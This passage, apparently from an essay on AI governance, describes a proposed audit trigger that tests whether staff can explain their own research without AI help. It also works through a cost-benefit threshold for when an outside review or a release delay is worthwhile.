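Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger based on people's understanding instead. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change in how a company trains its models, and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the staff couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and a team that failed repeatedly would lose permission to release its work. The auditors would still have to judge how much understanding is enough, but the consequence of failing would be fixed in advance.

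How sensitive a trigger should be depends on what it sets off. An action is worth taking if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost, or

$$p > \frac{C}{f \times L}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the harm, $L$ its size, $C$ the cost of acting and $f$ the share of the harm that acting would prevent. Suppose $L$ is 100. An outside review that costs 2 and prevents a tenth of the harm is worthwhile if $p$ is above 20%. Delaying a release, at a cost of 40, might prevent four fifths of the harm, and is worthwhile above 50%. If the harm has the 30% probability of the worrying outcome in the joint forecast, the developer should commission the review but not delay. A regulator who considers the harm twice as large would put the limit for a delay at 25%, and would order one on the basis of the same forecast.
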